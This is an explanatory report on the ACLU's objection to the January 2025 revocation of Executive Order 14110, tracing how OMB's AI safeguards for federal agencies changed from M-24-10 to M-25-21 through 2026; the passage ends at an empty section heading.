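# The ACLU's objection to the January 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110

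## The Biden order, the agency rules and the ACLU's view of them before 2025

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), on safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal executive branch, and a later president can revoke it. President Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025 through EO 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that people would lose protection when companies and government agencies use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans, benefits and policing.

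The ACLU, a civil-liberties organization, works in US courts, legislatures and communities to defend the rights that the Constitution and the laws guarantee. It works on AI because, in its view, the technology already affects who gets a job, a home, a loan or an education, and whom the police and intelligence agencies watch. In August 2023, before the order was issued, the ACLU wrote to Vice President Kamala Harris about what it hoped the order would do. The letter's subject line was *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023).

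How much people could lose from the January 2025 revocation depends on what the order and the rules under it required, and on how many of those requirements relied on Biden's authority alone.

### What EO 14110 ordered

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and combines two rather different projects. The first concerned the developers of the most powerful models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry for national defense, to have the Secretary of Commerce collect reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, powering cyberattacks or evading human control.

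These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Secretary set other thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The duty was only to disclose, as the order set no standard that a model had to meet before release. The duty also had little bearing on the ACLU's concerns, since software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers would normally fall far below the threshold.

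In the order's civil-rights provisions, Biden told departments to publish guidance, write reports and use the powers they already had. He wrote no new rules for employers or landlords. According to the Federal Register text, the Attorney General had a year to report on AI in the criminal justice system, including sentencing, bail, police surveillance and predictive policing, and to recommend safeguards and limits on use. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan for the automated systems that states and localities use in benefit programs, including notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The Secretary of Agriculture had to issue similar guidance for that department's benefit programs.

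The order gave the Secretary of Labor a year to publish guidance on nondiscrimination in hiring with AI, but only for federal contractors. It was weakest on lending, where it only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring the firms they regulate to check their lending models for bias. Both are independent regulators, which the order's definition of "agency" excluded.

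EO 14110 gave individuals no right to sue. Its final section disclaims any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, its officials or anyone else. The order required large AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report to the government, but it placed no new legal duties on ordinary employers, landlords or banks. Those businesses already had to obey statutes such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which no president can revoke. The order pressed agencies to explain how such statutes apply to AI and to enforce them accordingly, which could help a rejected tenant or borrower only if an agency acted.

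### What M-24-10 required of federal agencies

The firmest protections came from one subsection of the order, in which Biden instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB is the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies. It published a draft two days after Biden signed the order and received 208 written comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB issued the final memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

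M-24-10 governed AI that federal agencies build, use or buy. It called an AI use "rights-impacting" if the output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity, and if that decision had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of three things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, including education, housing, insurance, credit and employment;
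- access to critical government resources or services.

Because "principal basis" is open to interpretation, OMB listed fourteen groups of purposes that it presumed to be rights-impacting whenever AI would control or significantly influence the outcome. The list covered hiring, pay and firing, the allocation of loans, credit scoring, eligibility for benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. Its law enforcement purposes included predicting who will offend, identifying suspects, face matching, gunshot detection and license plate readers. Only an agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior post that the order had created, could rebut the presumption for a particular system, and a documented risk assessment had to come first.

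Before an agency used AI to help decide who qualifies for a benefit, for example, OMB required it to complete an impact assessment. The agency had to describe the system's purpose and expected benefit, preferably in numbers, as well as the ways the system could fail and the people it would affect most. It also had to assess where the data came from, how good it was, and whether it represented the people in question. The agency was not supposed to go ahead if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

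The agency then had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. If it had bought a closed product and could not see the code or the data, it still had to test it, for instance by sending it queries and studying the answers. Next, an "independent" office, meaning one that had played no direct part in developing the system, had to review the paperwork and the test results. The reviewer could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer, and OMB did not require an outside auditor.

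Agencies had to run further discrimination checks on rights-impacting systems. They had to record whether the data contained information on race, age or another protected characteristic, and measure whether each system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups than for others. OMB also wanted them to look for proxies, attributes that stand in for a protected characteristic. An agency that could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the AI for its decisions. Agencies also had to consult affected communities.

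Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it for declining performance and for discrimination, and people had to review it at least once a year and after any significant modification, with fresh real-world tests. Most of what an applicant would notice came at this stage. Under OMB's rules the agency had to:

- notify people when use of the AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, with a way to contact the agency and information on any right to appeal;
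- offer timely consideration by a human, and a remedy where appropriate, to anyone who contested the outcome;
- let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative.

Agencies had to provide human review and an opt-out only "where practicable", and they could delay notice during an active investigation. The opt-out did not apply to AI used solely for fraud detection, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. An applicant flagged by such a system for suspected fraud could therefore contest the result but could not opt out of the system's use.

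An agency that could not meet the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the AI until it could, unless it received an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. The agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

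The second ground is broad, and the officer who applied it was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. But the officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary with the reasons unless law or government-wide policy prevented it. M-24-10 therefore relied mostly on agencies to police themselves and disclose what they decided. The people affected could not enforce it, because the memorandum, like the order, created no rights for the public.

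The deadline also matters in judging what the rules achieved. The minimum practices had barely become binding when Trump revoked the order behind them, because the deadline fell seven weeks before he took office and agencies with an extension had until late 2025.

In September 2024, a companion memorandum, M-24-18, set rules for purchasing AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) quotes its central rule, which required agencies to ensure that the AI they acquired complied with M-24-10's risk requirements wherever it affected rights or safety. M-24-10 itself had only made recommendations on procurement. M-24-18 took its substance from M-24-10 and would be worth little without it.

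### Which duties did not depend on Biden

EO 14110 was one of several sources of AI duties for agencies. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has reviewed five laws and six executive orders that contain such requirements. Friedler and Selbst identify two statutes and EO 14110 as the sources of M-24-10. Friedler worked in Biden's White House science office and contributed to the memorandum.

The *AI in Government Act of 2020* required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, take public comment on a draft and update the memorandum every two years for a decade. Each agency must publish a plan to comply, or state in writing that it does not use AI and does not expect to. On discrimination, the Act requires only that the memorandum "identify best practices" for finding and reducing bias. It does not require agencies to test a system, notify anyone or switch anything off. The memorandum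 was due in September 2021, but OMB issued it two and a half years late, after Biden had set a deadline of his own.

Two years later, Congress passed the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). It requires agencies to keep a public inventory of their AI use cases for five years. It also requires OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with OMB guidance and protect privacy and civil rights in them, a provision that expires in December 2027. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole Act.

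Trump had addressed some of the same issues in his first term. His December 2020 order, EO 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), set nine principles for government AI outside defense and national security, including that it be lawful, accurate, understandable, regularly monitored and transparent. The order started the annual inventories. It also told agencies to plan to fix or retire AI that conflicted with it, but they only had to "strive" to carry out those plans, as far as resources allowed. EO 13960 didn't give individuals a right to sue either. EO 14110 built on EO 13960 without repealing it.

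| Duty | Where it came from | Effect of revoking EO 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| An OMB memorandum on agency AI, with agency compliance plans | AI in Government Act of 2020 | None; OMB must still have a memorandum |
| Public AI use case inventory | Advancing American AI Act; EO 13960 | None until the Act's five years run out, and EO 13960 remains |
| AI contracts in line with OMB guidance | Advancing American AI Act | None before December 2027, but the content follows the guidance |
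| Fixing or retiring AI that breaks the nine principles | EO 13960 | None |
| Chief AI Officers; minimum practices, including bias checks, notice and human review | EO 14110, through M-24-10 | OMB no longer has to require them |
| Opt-out | M-24-10; EO 14110 did not list it | OMB can drop it |
| Safety reports by developers of powerful models | EO 14110, under the Defense Production Act | The instruction to collect them ends |

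The statutes guaranteed a memorandum of some kind and a public list of AI uses. The provisions that would have helped someone turned down by an algorithm came from Biden's order and OMB's choices in carrying it out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) fits this division, as it still cites the Advancing American AI Act and EO 13960 as grounds for the inventory.

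Revoking the order removed the president's instruction that OMB require tests and notices, but OMB kept its power to require them. M-24-10 also stayed in place until April 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

### "An important step, but only a step"

The ACLU supported these rules with reservations while they were in force. On the day OMB released M-24-10, Cody Venzke, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, called it "an important step, but only a step". The organization praised the memorandum's broad definition of rights-impacting AI and its new openness about waivers, but also listed several gaps, most of which can be confirmed in the text.

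The largest gap was national security. M-24-10 did not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. The ACLU pointed out that these agencies were rushing to use AI in deciding whom to surveil, put on watchlists and even target with lethal weapons, and argued that they lacked specific, enforceable rules. OMB answered in a footnote that other policies governed such systems, including Defense Department and intelligence-community principles on AI ethics. Biden had also ordered a separate national security memorandum, which he issued in October 2024. His instructions called for risk-management practices where national security AI might affect the rights or safety of people in the United States, so the administration had accepted that there was a gap.

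The ACLU's case on law enforcement was more mixed. The group warned that exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information might undermine the memorandum. Those exceptions mainly reduced transparency, by weakening public notice. Police uses still took up one of the longest entries on OMB's list of presumed rights-impacting purposes, and a federal agency that used face matching still had to test it and check it for bias unless it obtained a waiver. Another civil-rights group, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, welcomed EO 14110 overall but made a related complaint that the order had agencies study AI in criminal justice without sufficiently addressing harmful uses such as discriminatory facial recognition.

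The ACLU's last complaint was that M-24-10 did not cover state agencies "even if they receive federal funds". OMB could have made the minimum practices a condition of federal grants, but it only encouraged agencies to consider them when setting grant criteria. State and local governments do most of the policing in the United States and run many of its benefit programs, so M-24-10 left out a large share of the decisions that worried the ACLU. A city police department that used federal money to run predictive software had no duty under M-24-10 to test it, before or after Biden's order was revoked.

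## The revocation and the ACLU's objection in early 2025

Trump's revocation of EO 14110 was expected. He had begun promising it soon after Biden signed the order, according to Fortune (2024), and the Republican Party added the promise to its election platform in July 2024. Republicans called the order "dangerous", as Defense One (2024) reported, and complained that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They instead promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. The platform's two sentences on AI do not mention hiring, lending, benefits or policing.

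On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the ACLU of Massachusetts published copies of more than 250 federal documents and web pages on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and biometric surveillance, because it feared that the new administration would not keep them available. The archive includes EO 14110, M-24-10 and dozens of agencies' compliance plans and AI inventories. It also includes the hiring software guidance issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC took its AI guidance offline two weeks later.

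The affiliate also named the Biden-era work it valued most: a directive that made government AI more transparent, Federal Trade Commission cases against location-data brokers, and a Justice Department lawsuit accusing the software company RealPage of helping landlords fix rents. The cases against the brokers and RealPage relied on existing consumer-protection and antitrust law, so revoking EO 14110 could not end them, though a new administration could drop them or choose not to bring similar ones.

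### Two orders in four days

On 20 January, hours after returning to the White House, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which is mostly a list of the Biden actions it revokes. Trump's *Executive Order 14236* (2025) puts the total at 78. EO 14110 is 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump gave no reason for including it. The opening section of EO 14148 attacks diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, border policy and "climate extremism", and does not mention AI.

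The revocation immediately ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government, as MacKenzie noted for the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The rules for federal agencies survived for the moment, since neither M-24-10 nor its companion on purchasing, M-24-18, was on Trump's list of revoked actions. He told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked actions and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". He also ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, which would include the October 2024 memorandum on AI. Two days later, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), the law firm Wiley advised its clients to watch OMB because the future of the agency's guidance was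 uncertain.

Trump answered part of that question on 23 January. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise both memoranda "as necessary" to fit a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". It also required his advisers to review agencies' other actions under EO 14110, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. But it did not suspend M-24-10 in the meantime. The White House (2025) announced OMB's new versions in April, after the deadline, so Biden's minimum practices formally bound agencies for more than two months after Trump revoked EO 14110.

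It is less clear how firmly they bound anyone in those weeks. Trump wanted agencies to grant "all available exemptions" from conflicting policies they could not change at once, until they could change them. M-24-10 allowed waivers, and a willing Chief AI Officer might have read this as encouragement to use them. Eric Gastfriend, the executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the first order (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*).

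People also disagreed about how much the revocation could still undo. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the order's work was "completed, whether or not it's rescinded". The story appears on First Amendment Watch as *Trump Rescinds Biden’s Executive Order on AI Safety*. She was right about the reports and recommendations, which states and companies could still use, but M-24-10 required agencies to keep testing and monitoring their systems for as long as they used them.

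In Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025), Nik Marda, a former technology official in Biden's White House, said that EO 14179 looked like an attempt to remove all civil-rights protections from the government's own use of AI. He noted that Trump's 2020 order on government AI had named civil rights as an objective, while the new one did not mention them. The omission was a reasonable warning sign, though Trump had left the content of the rules to OMB.

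### What the ACLU said, and when

The national ACLU responded quickly to Trump's first orders, but it did not start with AI. *Trump's Executive Orders Rolling Back DEI and Accessibility Efforts, Explained* (Moore, 2025), published on 24 January, attacked the orders against diversity programs and did not discuss AI.

By 28 January, Olga Akselrod, a senior counsel in the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, had commented on Trump's approach to AI. *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025) quoted her as saying that his actions sent "a clear signal" that he would speed up AI "without guardrails to protect people from the real-world harms". Trump had signed both orders by then, and Akselrod was talking about his AI policy as a whole, not only the revocation.

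The ACLU's fuller case is in an explainer by Akselrod and Venzke, which ACLU affiliates republished without a date. The two lawyers mention that agencies had removed AI guidance for jobseekers from their websites, which happened in late January, and they treat OMB's revision as still to come, so they must have written it between then and early April. They discuss the revocation, EO 14179, the removed guidance and a separate order on federal hiring. According to the ACLU (2025), it also led a coalition letter on 6 March urging the administration to keep key safeguards.

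### Modest rules and fast adoption

Akselrod and Venzke call Biden's protections "fledgling" and "modest", and say they covered "at least some" of the federal government's uses of AI. They defend public transparency, internal oversight by officials such as Chief AI Officers, and regular testing meant to show whether a tool complied with civil-rights law, worked accurately and made good use of an agency's resources. They argue that these were common-sense steps for any agency trying out a powerful technology, and that Trump had no reason to discard them.

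This is a fair description of M-24-10, but it limits the objection. Modest rules are easier to defend, but it is also harder to show that people lost a great deal with them. Other critics were less careful. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, a nonprofit, said in Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* that EO 14110 had protected families from AI discrimination in housing and criminal justice, but on both subjects Biden had mostly asked agencies for guidance and reports.

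The two lawyers then argue that faster adoption is itself a danger. Companies and agencies had already adopted automated tools without first checking that they were fair or suited to the task, so if the government now pushed for faster adoption with fewer checks, the same errors would affect more people. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion is a forecast, and for federal agencies it depended on how much of the testing OMB would cut. Akselrod and Venzke treated that as nearly settled when they wrote that Trump was "set to completely roll back" the protections.

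### Two cases of harm

The explainer's most serious claim is that faulty AI systems already deprive people of jobs and benefits. Akselrod and Venzke write that AI ranks some applicants below equally qualified candidates, and that agencies cut people's benefits or flag them for fraud because of erroneous or unfair results. They cite no cases or figures. Documented cases exist, and they help show what EO 14110 could and could not have done.

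In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified people. One applicant noticed the problem when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and paid $365,000 to settle in 2023. The ACLU of Massachusetts saved both the lawsuit and the settlement in its archive.

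EO 14110 would have added little here. The EEOC brought the case under an existing age discrimination law more than a year before Biden signed the order, and the hiring guidance the order called for covered only federal contractors. The case also only partly matches the ACLU's claim, because a fixed age limit is much cruder than a system that ranks candidates, which makes the discrimination easier to prove.

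The ACLU of Idaho brought *K.W. v. Armstrong* on behalf of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Idaho's Medicaid program used a formula to set their individual care budgets, and some people's budgets fell sharply. The state had built the formula from past records but discarded about two-thirds of them because of errors and implausible entries. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated the constitutional right to due process, in part because the formula produced arbitrary results.

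M-24-10 would not have applied to Idaho's formula, because a state ran the program. Biden also ordered a federal plan for state benefit systems, but it could only be advisory. A federal agency would have had to assess the data before using the same formula, and an honest reviewer would almost certainly have noticed a problem with two-thirds of the records.

In both cases the remedy came from older law, after the damage was done. M-24-10 was meant to catch such faults beforehand, but it covered only systems that federal agencies used. The ACLU's objection is therefore strongest for federal decisions, such as those on veterans' or Social Security benefits, and weaker for decisions by private employers and state programs.

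### Waste, influence and innovation

Akselrod and Venzke also appeal to the administration's own interests. They write that automated systems governments introduce without safeguards have often proved costly, inaccurate and inefficient, which defeats the usual purpose of buying them. They give no example here either, but Idaho is one, since the state spent about four years in court over its formula and lost. The appeal to self-interest may be their most persuasive point for readers who care little about civil-rights policy. An agency that has to test a product before relying on it is less likely to pay for one that doesn't work.

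The ACLU's argument about who benefits is more speculative. The organization sees the rollback as a sign of the technology industry's power in the new administration, and points to appointments and the use of AI to "probe and slash" government programs and grants. It also cites an order telling agencies to "integrate modern technology" into hiring. It fears that this is veiled language for products such as automated video interviews, gamified tests and chatbots, but the words it quotes do not mention AI.

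Some circumstantial evidence supports the wider point. Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his special adviser on AI, and the ACLU of Massachusetts noted that Apple, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had given far more to Trump's inauguration than to Biden's. This does not prove that donations or appointments caused the revocation, which Trump had promised long before. Developers of the largest models benefited most directly from the revocation, while sellers of hiring software gained very little.

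Finally, Akselrod and Venzke deny that safeguards impede innovation. They argue that safeguards make innovation improve people's lives, and that technology that worsens discrimination is not progress. This argument concerns the purpose of innovation and leaves open whether, and by how much, testing and paperwork slow companies or agencies down.

### The White House's reasons

The administration gave its reasons on 23 January, three days after the revocation, in a fact sheet on EO 14179 titled *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (White House, 2025). It said that Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies developing and deploying AI, and that these would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. It added that AI development must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The fact sheet also credits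 EO 14179 with revoking Biden's order, although Trump had already revoked it through EO 14148.

The complaint about burden had some basis for developers of the largest models, who had to report to the government. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had warned in 2024 that onerous rules would hold the United States back while China advanced, but the White House did not quantify the burden. Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale and a supporter of the new administration's approach, found Biden's order too long but declined to tell the Associated Press which part was harmful.

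The complaint is hard to sustain for companies that only use AI to choose staff or borrowers. The employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2025) called the revocation "largely symbolic" for employers because Biden had imposed no direct requirements on them. This undercuts any claim by the White House that it lifted a heavy burden from ordinary employers, or by the ACLU that job applicants lost a binding protection against them.

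Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025) that the reporting duty gave officials private access to powerful models and let them press developers for "fixes" before release. He called this an attempt to build censorship into AI. He also argued that overzealous efforts against bias make models less accurate, and cited the historically false images of people that Google's Gemini had produced.

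The Gemini images show the risk of clumsy corrections, but they are not evidence that officials demanded those corrections. EO 14110 set no standard for what a model could say, and the public knows little about the confidential exchanges between companies and the government. Cochrane's objection also has little to do with the ACLU's main concern. An agency that checks whether its benefits software wrongly rejects disabled people is looking for errors in its own decisions, which does not affect anyone's speech.

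Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected instead to the method, saying in July 2024 that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Supporters of the safeguards also had reason to take this seriously, since Trump could end the safeguards in a day because they had never been put into a statute.

EPIC (2025), a privacy group, challenged the claim about burden on 31 January, saying there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI. The Center for American Progress focused more on motive. Its statement *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, issued on the day of the revocation, called the repeal "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires". Neither group focused on jobs, loans and benefits as the ACLU did.

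### Would companies correct bias themselves?

Some analysts expected the revocation to change little in practice, because companies had their own reasons to avoid discrimination. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Washington Examiner that bias usually comes from the historical data behind a system and rarely from bad intent. He said a discriminatory product embarrasses a serious company, so developers and users try to remove the bias. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Roll Call that companies would probably keep working on the problem even if the federal government paid it less attention.

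David Walton, an employment lawyer who advises companies at the firm Fisher Phillips, told Cullen that Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, already forbids employers from using biased tools. "Biden's EO didn't change that, and Trump's EO didn't change that," he said.

Akselrod partly replied to this in her comments to Cullen. She said the EEOC's guidance had given employers "critical information" and reminded workers of their rights, and that removing it would increase uncertainty and legal risk for employers and worsen existing harms to workers. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to represent employers, agreed that businesses rely on such guidance where courts have not yet ruled. Calidas himself accepted that federal standards could help companies remove bias "more effectively for less money", so the two camps were closer on private companies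 than their language suggests.

Reputation and lawsuits also work only if someone discovers the discrimination. The iTutorGroup applicant discovered it by changing her date of birth, but a person whom software ranks 40th out of 300 has no test that simple. Joseph Lockinger, an employers' lawyer at the firm Cooley, told Cullen that agencies might now open fewer investigations on their own, though workers could still sue. That would leave more of the work of detecting discrimination to people who may not know that an algorithm rejected them.

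The argument from reputation is even weaker for government. A company with a biased product can lose customers, but someone who depends on a federal benefit cannot take their claim to a competing agency. M-24-10 required agencies to look for discrimination before anyone complained, and after EO 14179, OMB would decide whether to keep that requirement.

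## What became of the federal safeguards, March 2025 to December 2026

OMB kept most of M-24-10's minimum practices after the revocation of Executive Order 14110. When it rewrote the memorandum in April 2025, it retained the requirements for tests, impact assessments and appeals. But it dropped the requirement to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision against them, and it gave agencies another year to comply.

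### The letter of 6 March 2025

The ACLU (2025) and 12 other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance, tried to influence the rewrite in a letter to OMB's director, Russell Vought. They asked him to keep the minimum practices and the transparency provisions, which covered AI use case inventories and notices to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. They did not ask for EO 14110 to be restored.

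They argued that AI already shaped government decisions about people's lives, so the public needed to see how agencies used it and agencies needed to weigh the risks. They also said that federal law required both provisions and that Trump himself had established their predecessors in his first term.

The groups were right that Congress requires inventories, but their legal argument for the minimum practices was weaker. It relied on the AI in Government Act, which OMB could arguably have satisfied with a list of suggestions.

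The groups' appeal to Trump's record was stronger. In his 2020 order on government AI, Trump told agencies to look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", which is close to the test in M-24-10. The groups also quoted OMB guidance from November 2020 on discrimination and disclosure. That guidance was a weaker precedent because it covered how agencies regulate private companies' AI, not the government's own systems.

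The coalition also tied notice to due process, a link that OMB did not keep. Due process is the constitutional rule that the government must tell people before it takes away their liberty or property and let them contest it.

### M-25-21 compared with M-24-10

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, which rescinded M-24-10. In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. In M-25-21, OMB nevertheless told agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

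| Duty | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use case inventory | Yearly, with plain-language descriptions of covered systems | Yearly | Kept, without the plain-language rule |
| Listed uses that count automatically | AI that controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI that is a principal basis for the decision | Narrowed |
| Exempting a listed use | Chief AI Officer only, after a risk assessment; report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", in writing; OMB can ask to see it | Loosened |
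| Impact assessment | No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Adds costs, savings and the signature of the official who accepts the risk | Changed |
| Testing before use | Conditions as close as possible to real use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Kept |
| Independent review inside the agency | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Discrimination checks | Look for proxies and compare results across demographic groups | Describe data on protected groups and plan against unlawful discrimination | Weakened |
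| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic review "where feasible" | Loosened |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate | Kept |
| Opt-out | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback | Weakened |
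| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified | New exemption |
| Waivers | Two grounds; report to OMB and publish a summary | Same | Kept |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 | Reset |

The second row matters more than it may seem to, because the list of presumed uses adds much less to the definition in M-25-21 than it did in M-24-10. Both memoranda define the covered category by whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. M-24-10's list also covered any system that significantly influenced the outcome, but M-25-21 applies the principal-basis test to the list as well.

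OMB's list in M-25-21 is also shorter. It omits four of the eight kinds of use that the coalition's letter had picked out from M-24-10's list: reading people's emotions or detecting deception, copying someone's likeness or voice, surveilling children at school, and making recommendations on child welfare or custody. FedScoop, a government technology news site, noted that election integrity was missing too. An agency can still find that such a use is high-impact under the general definition, but it no longer has to presume so.

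OMB replaced the purchasing rules at the same time, issuing M-25-22 in place of M-24-18. The National Law Review listed a strong preference for American-made AI among the main changes in the two new memoranda. Like M-24-18, M-25-22 can protect the public only as far as the main memorandum does.

### A benefits claim flagged as fraud

Suppose a federal agency runs software over benefit claims, the software marks one as fraudulent, and the agency stops the payments.

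M-24-10 required the agency to notify the claimant, no later than when any investigation allowed it. OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that required notice. The claimant could then ask for a person to consider the case, but could not opt out of the software.

The agency had to withdraw the tool if it missed the deadline for the minimum practices without an extension or waiver, or if it could not reduce discrimination and other risks to people's rights to an acceptable level.

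M-25-21 still lists fraud detection in government services as a presumed high-impact use. An agency must test, assess and monitor such a tool, and must stop using it if it does not meet the minimum practices or if the agency cannot properly reduce its risks. When appropriate, claimants should still get "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, which the agency may provide through its existing appeals process.

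But OMB no longer requires the agency to tell the claimant that software was involved, though other law may require a notice that the payments have stopped. A claimant who doesn't know that a program flagged the claim has no reason to ask what data it used or whether the data was right, and may spend the appeal proving their income when the fault lies in the model.

The minimum practices also depend on the agency accepting that the flag is a principal basis for its decision. If it concludes that a caseworker decides and the software only helps, none of them apply.

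### The ACLU's reaction

The ACLU was much warmer about M-25-21 than its earlier warnings had suggested it would be. Its April 2025 statement welcomed that the guidance kept testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, appeals, human oversight, and the duty to discontinue AI that is not safe or fair enough. Cody Venzke said the guidance recognized that AI must "work for the American people". The ACLU's main criticism was that OMB had removed the requirement for express notice of adverse decisions, which it said weakened transparency for the people affected.

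This undercuts part of the earlier objection. Weeks before, Venzke and Akselrod had written that Trump was "set to completely roll back" Biden's protections. The ACLU's own statement shows that the forecast was wrong about the rules on federal agencies. The think tank Brookings came to a similar view in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

If anything, the ACLU understated what people had lost, because its statement named only the loss of notice. OMB had also dropped the opt-out and the requirement that agencies compare a system's performance across demographic groups. The loss of the group comparison is probably more serious for a civil-rights organization, because a tool can be accurate on average and still fail one group badly, and an agency that never compares the groups may not find out.

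### A year to comply

OMB rescinded M-24-10 immediately but gave agencies 365 days to document the new practices, so until 3 April 2026 agencies could keep using high-impact AI that did not yet meet them.

In May 2025, a month after the change, immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) still had not finished an impact assessment for the app in January 2026, and had set up neither an appeal process nor a fail-safe. M-24-10 would have required ICE to finish the assessment or obtain a waiver before agents used the app. This case supports the ACLU's warning about policing, although the direct cause was OMB's new timetable, not the revocation of EO 14110.

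Agencies were also late in publishing their plans for complying with M-25-21. The plans were due by the end of September 2025, and FedScoop could find only about 20. OMB then moved the deadline for the 2025 inventories from December to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown.

The combined inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists about 3,600 uses of AI. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that is nearly 70% more than the year before. Some of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425 after it began to include research projects. Still, most agencies reported increases, which fits the ACLU's expectation that adoption would speed up.

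Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, analyzed the same inventory in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) and counted 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total, compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, or 16.5%. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on risks. This is a poor result, but agencies had begun publishing these inventories before the April deadline, so a blank field did not yet mean an agency had broken the rules.

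### The April 2026 deadline

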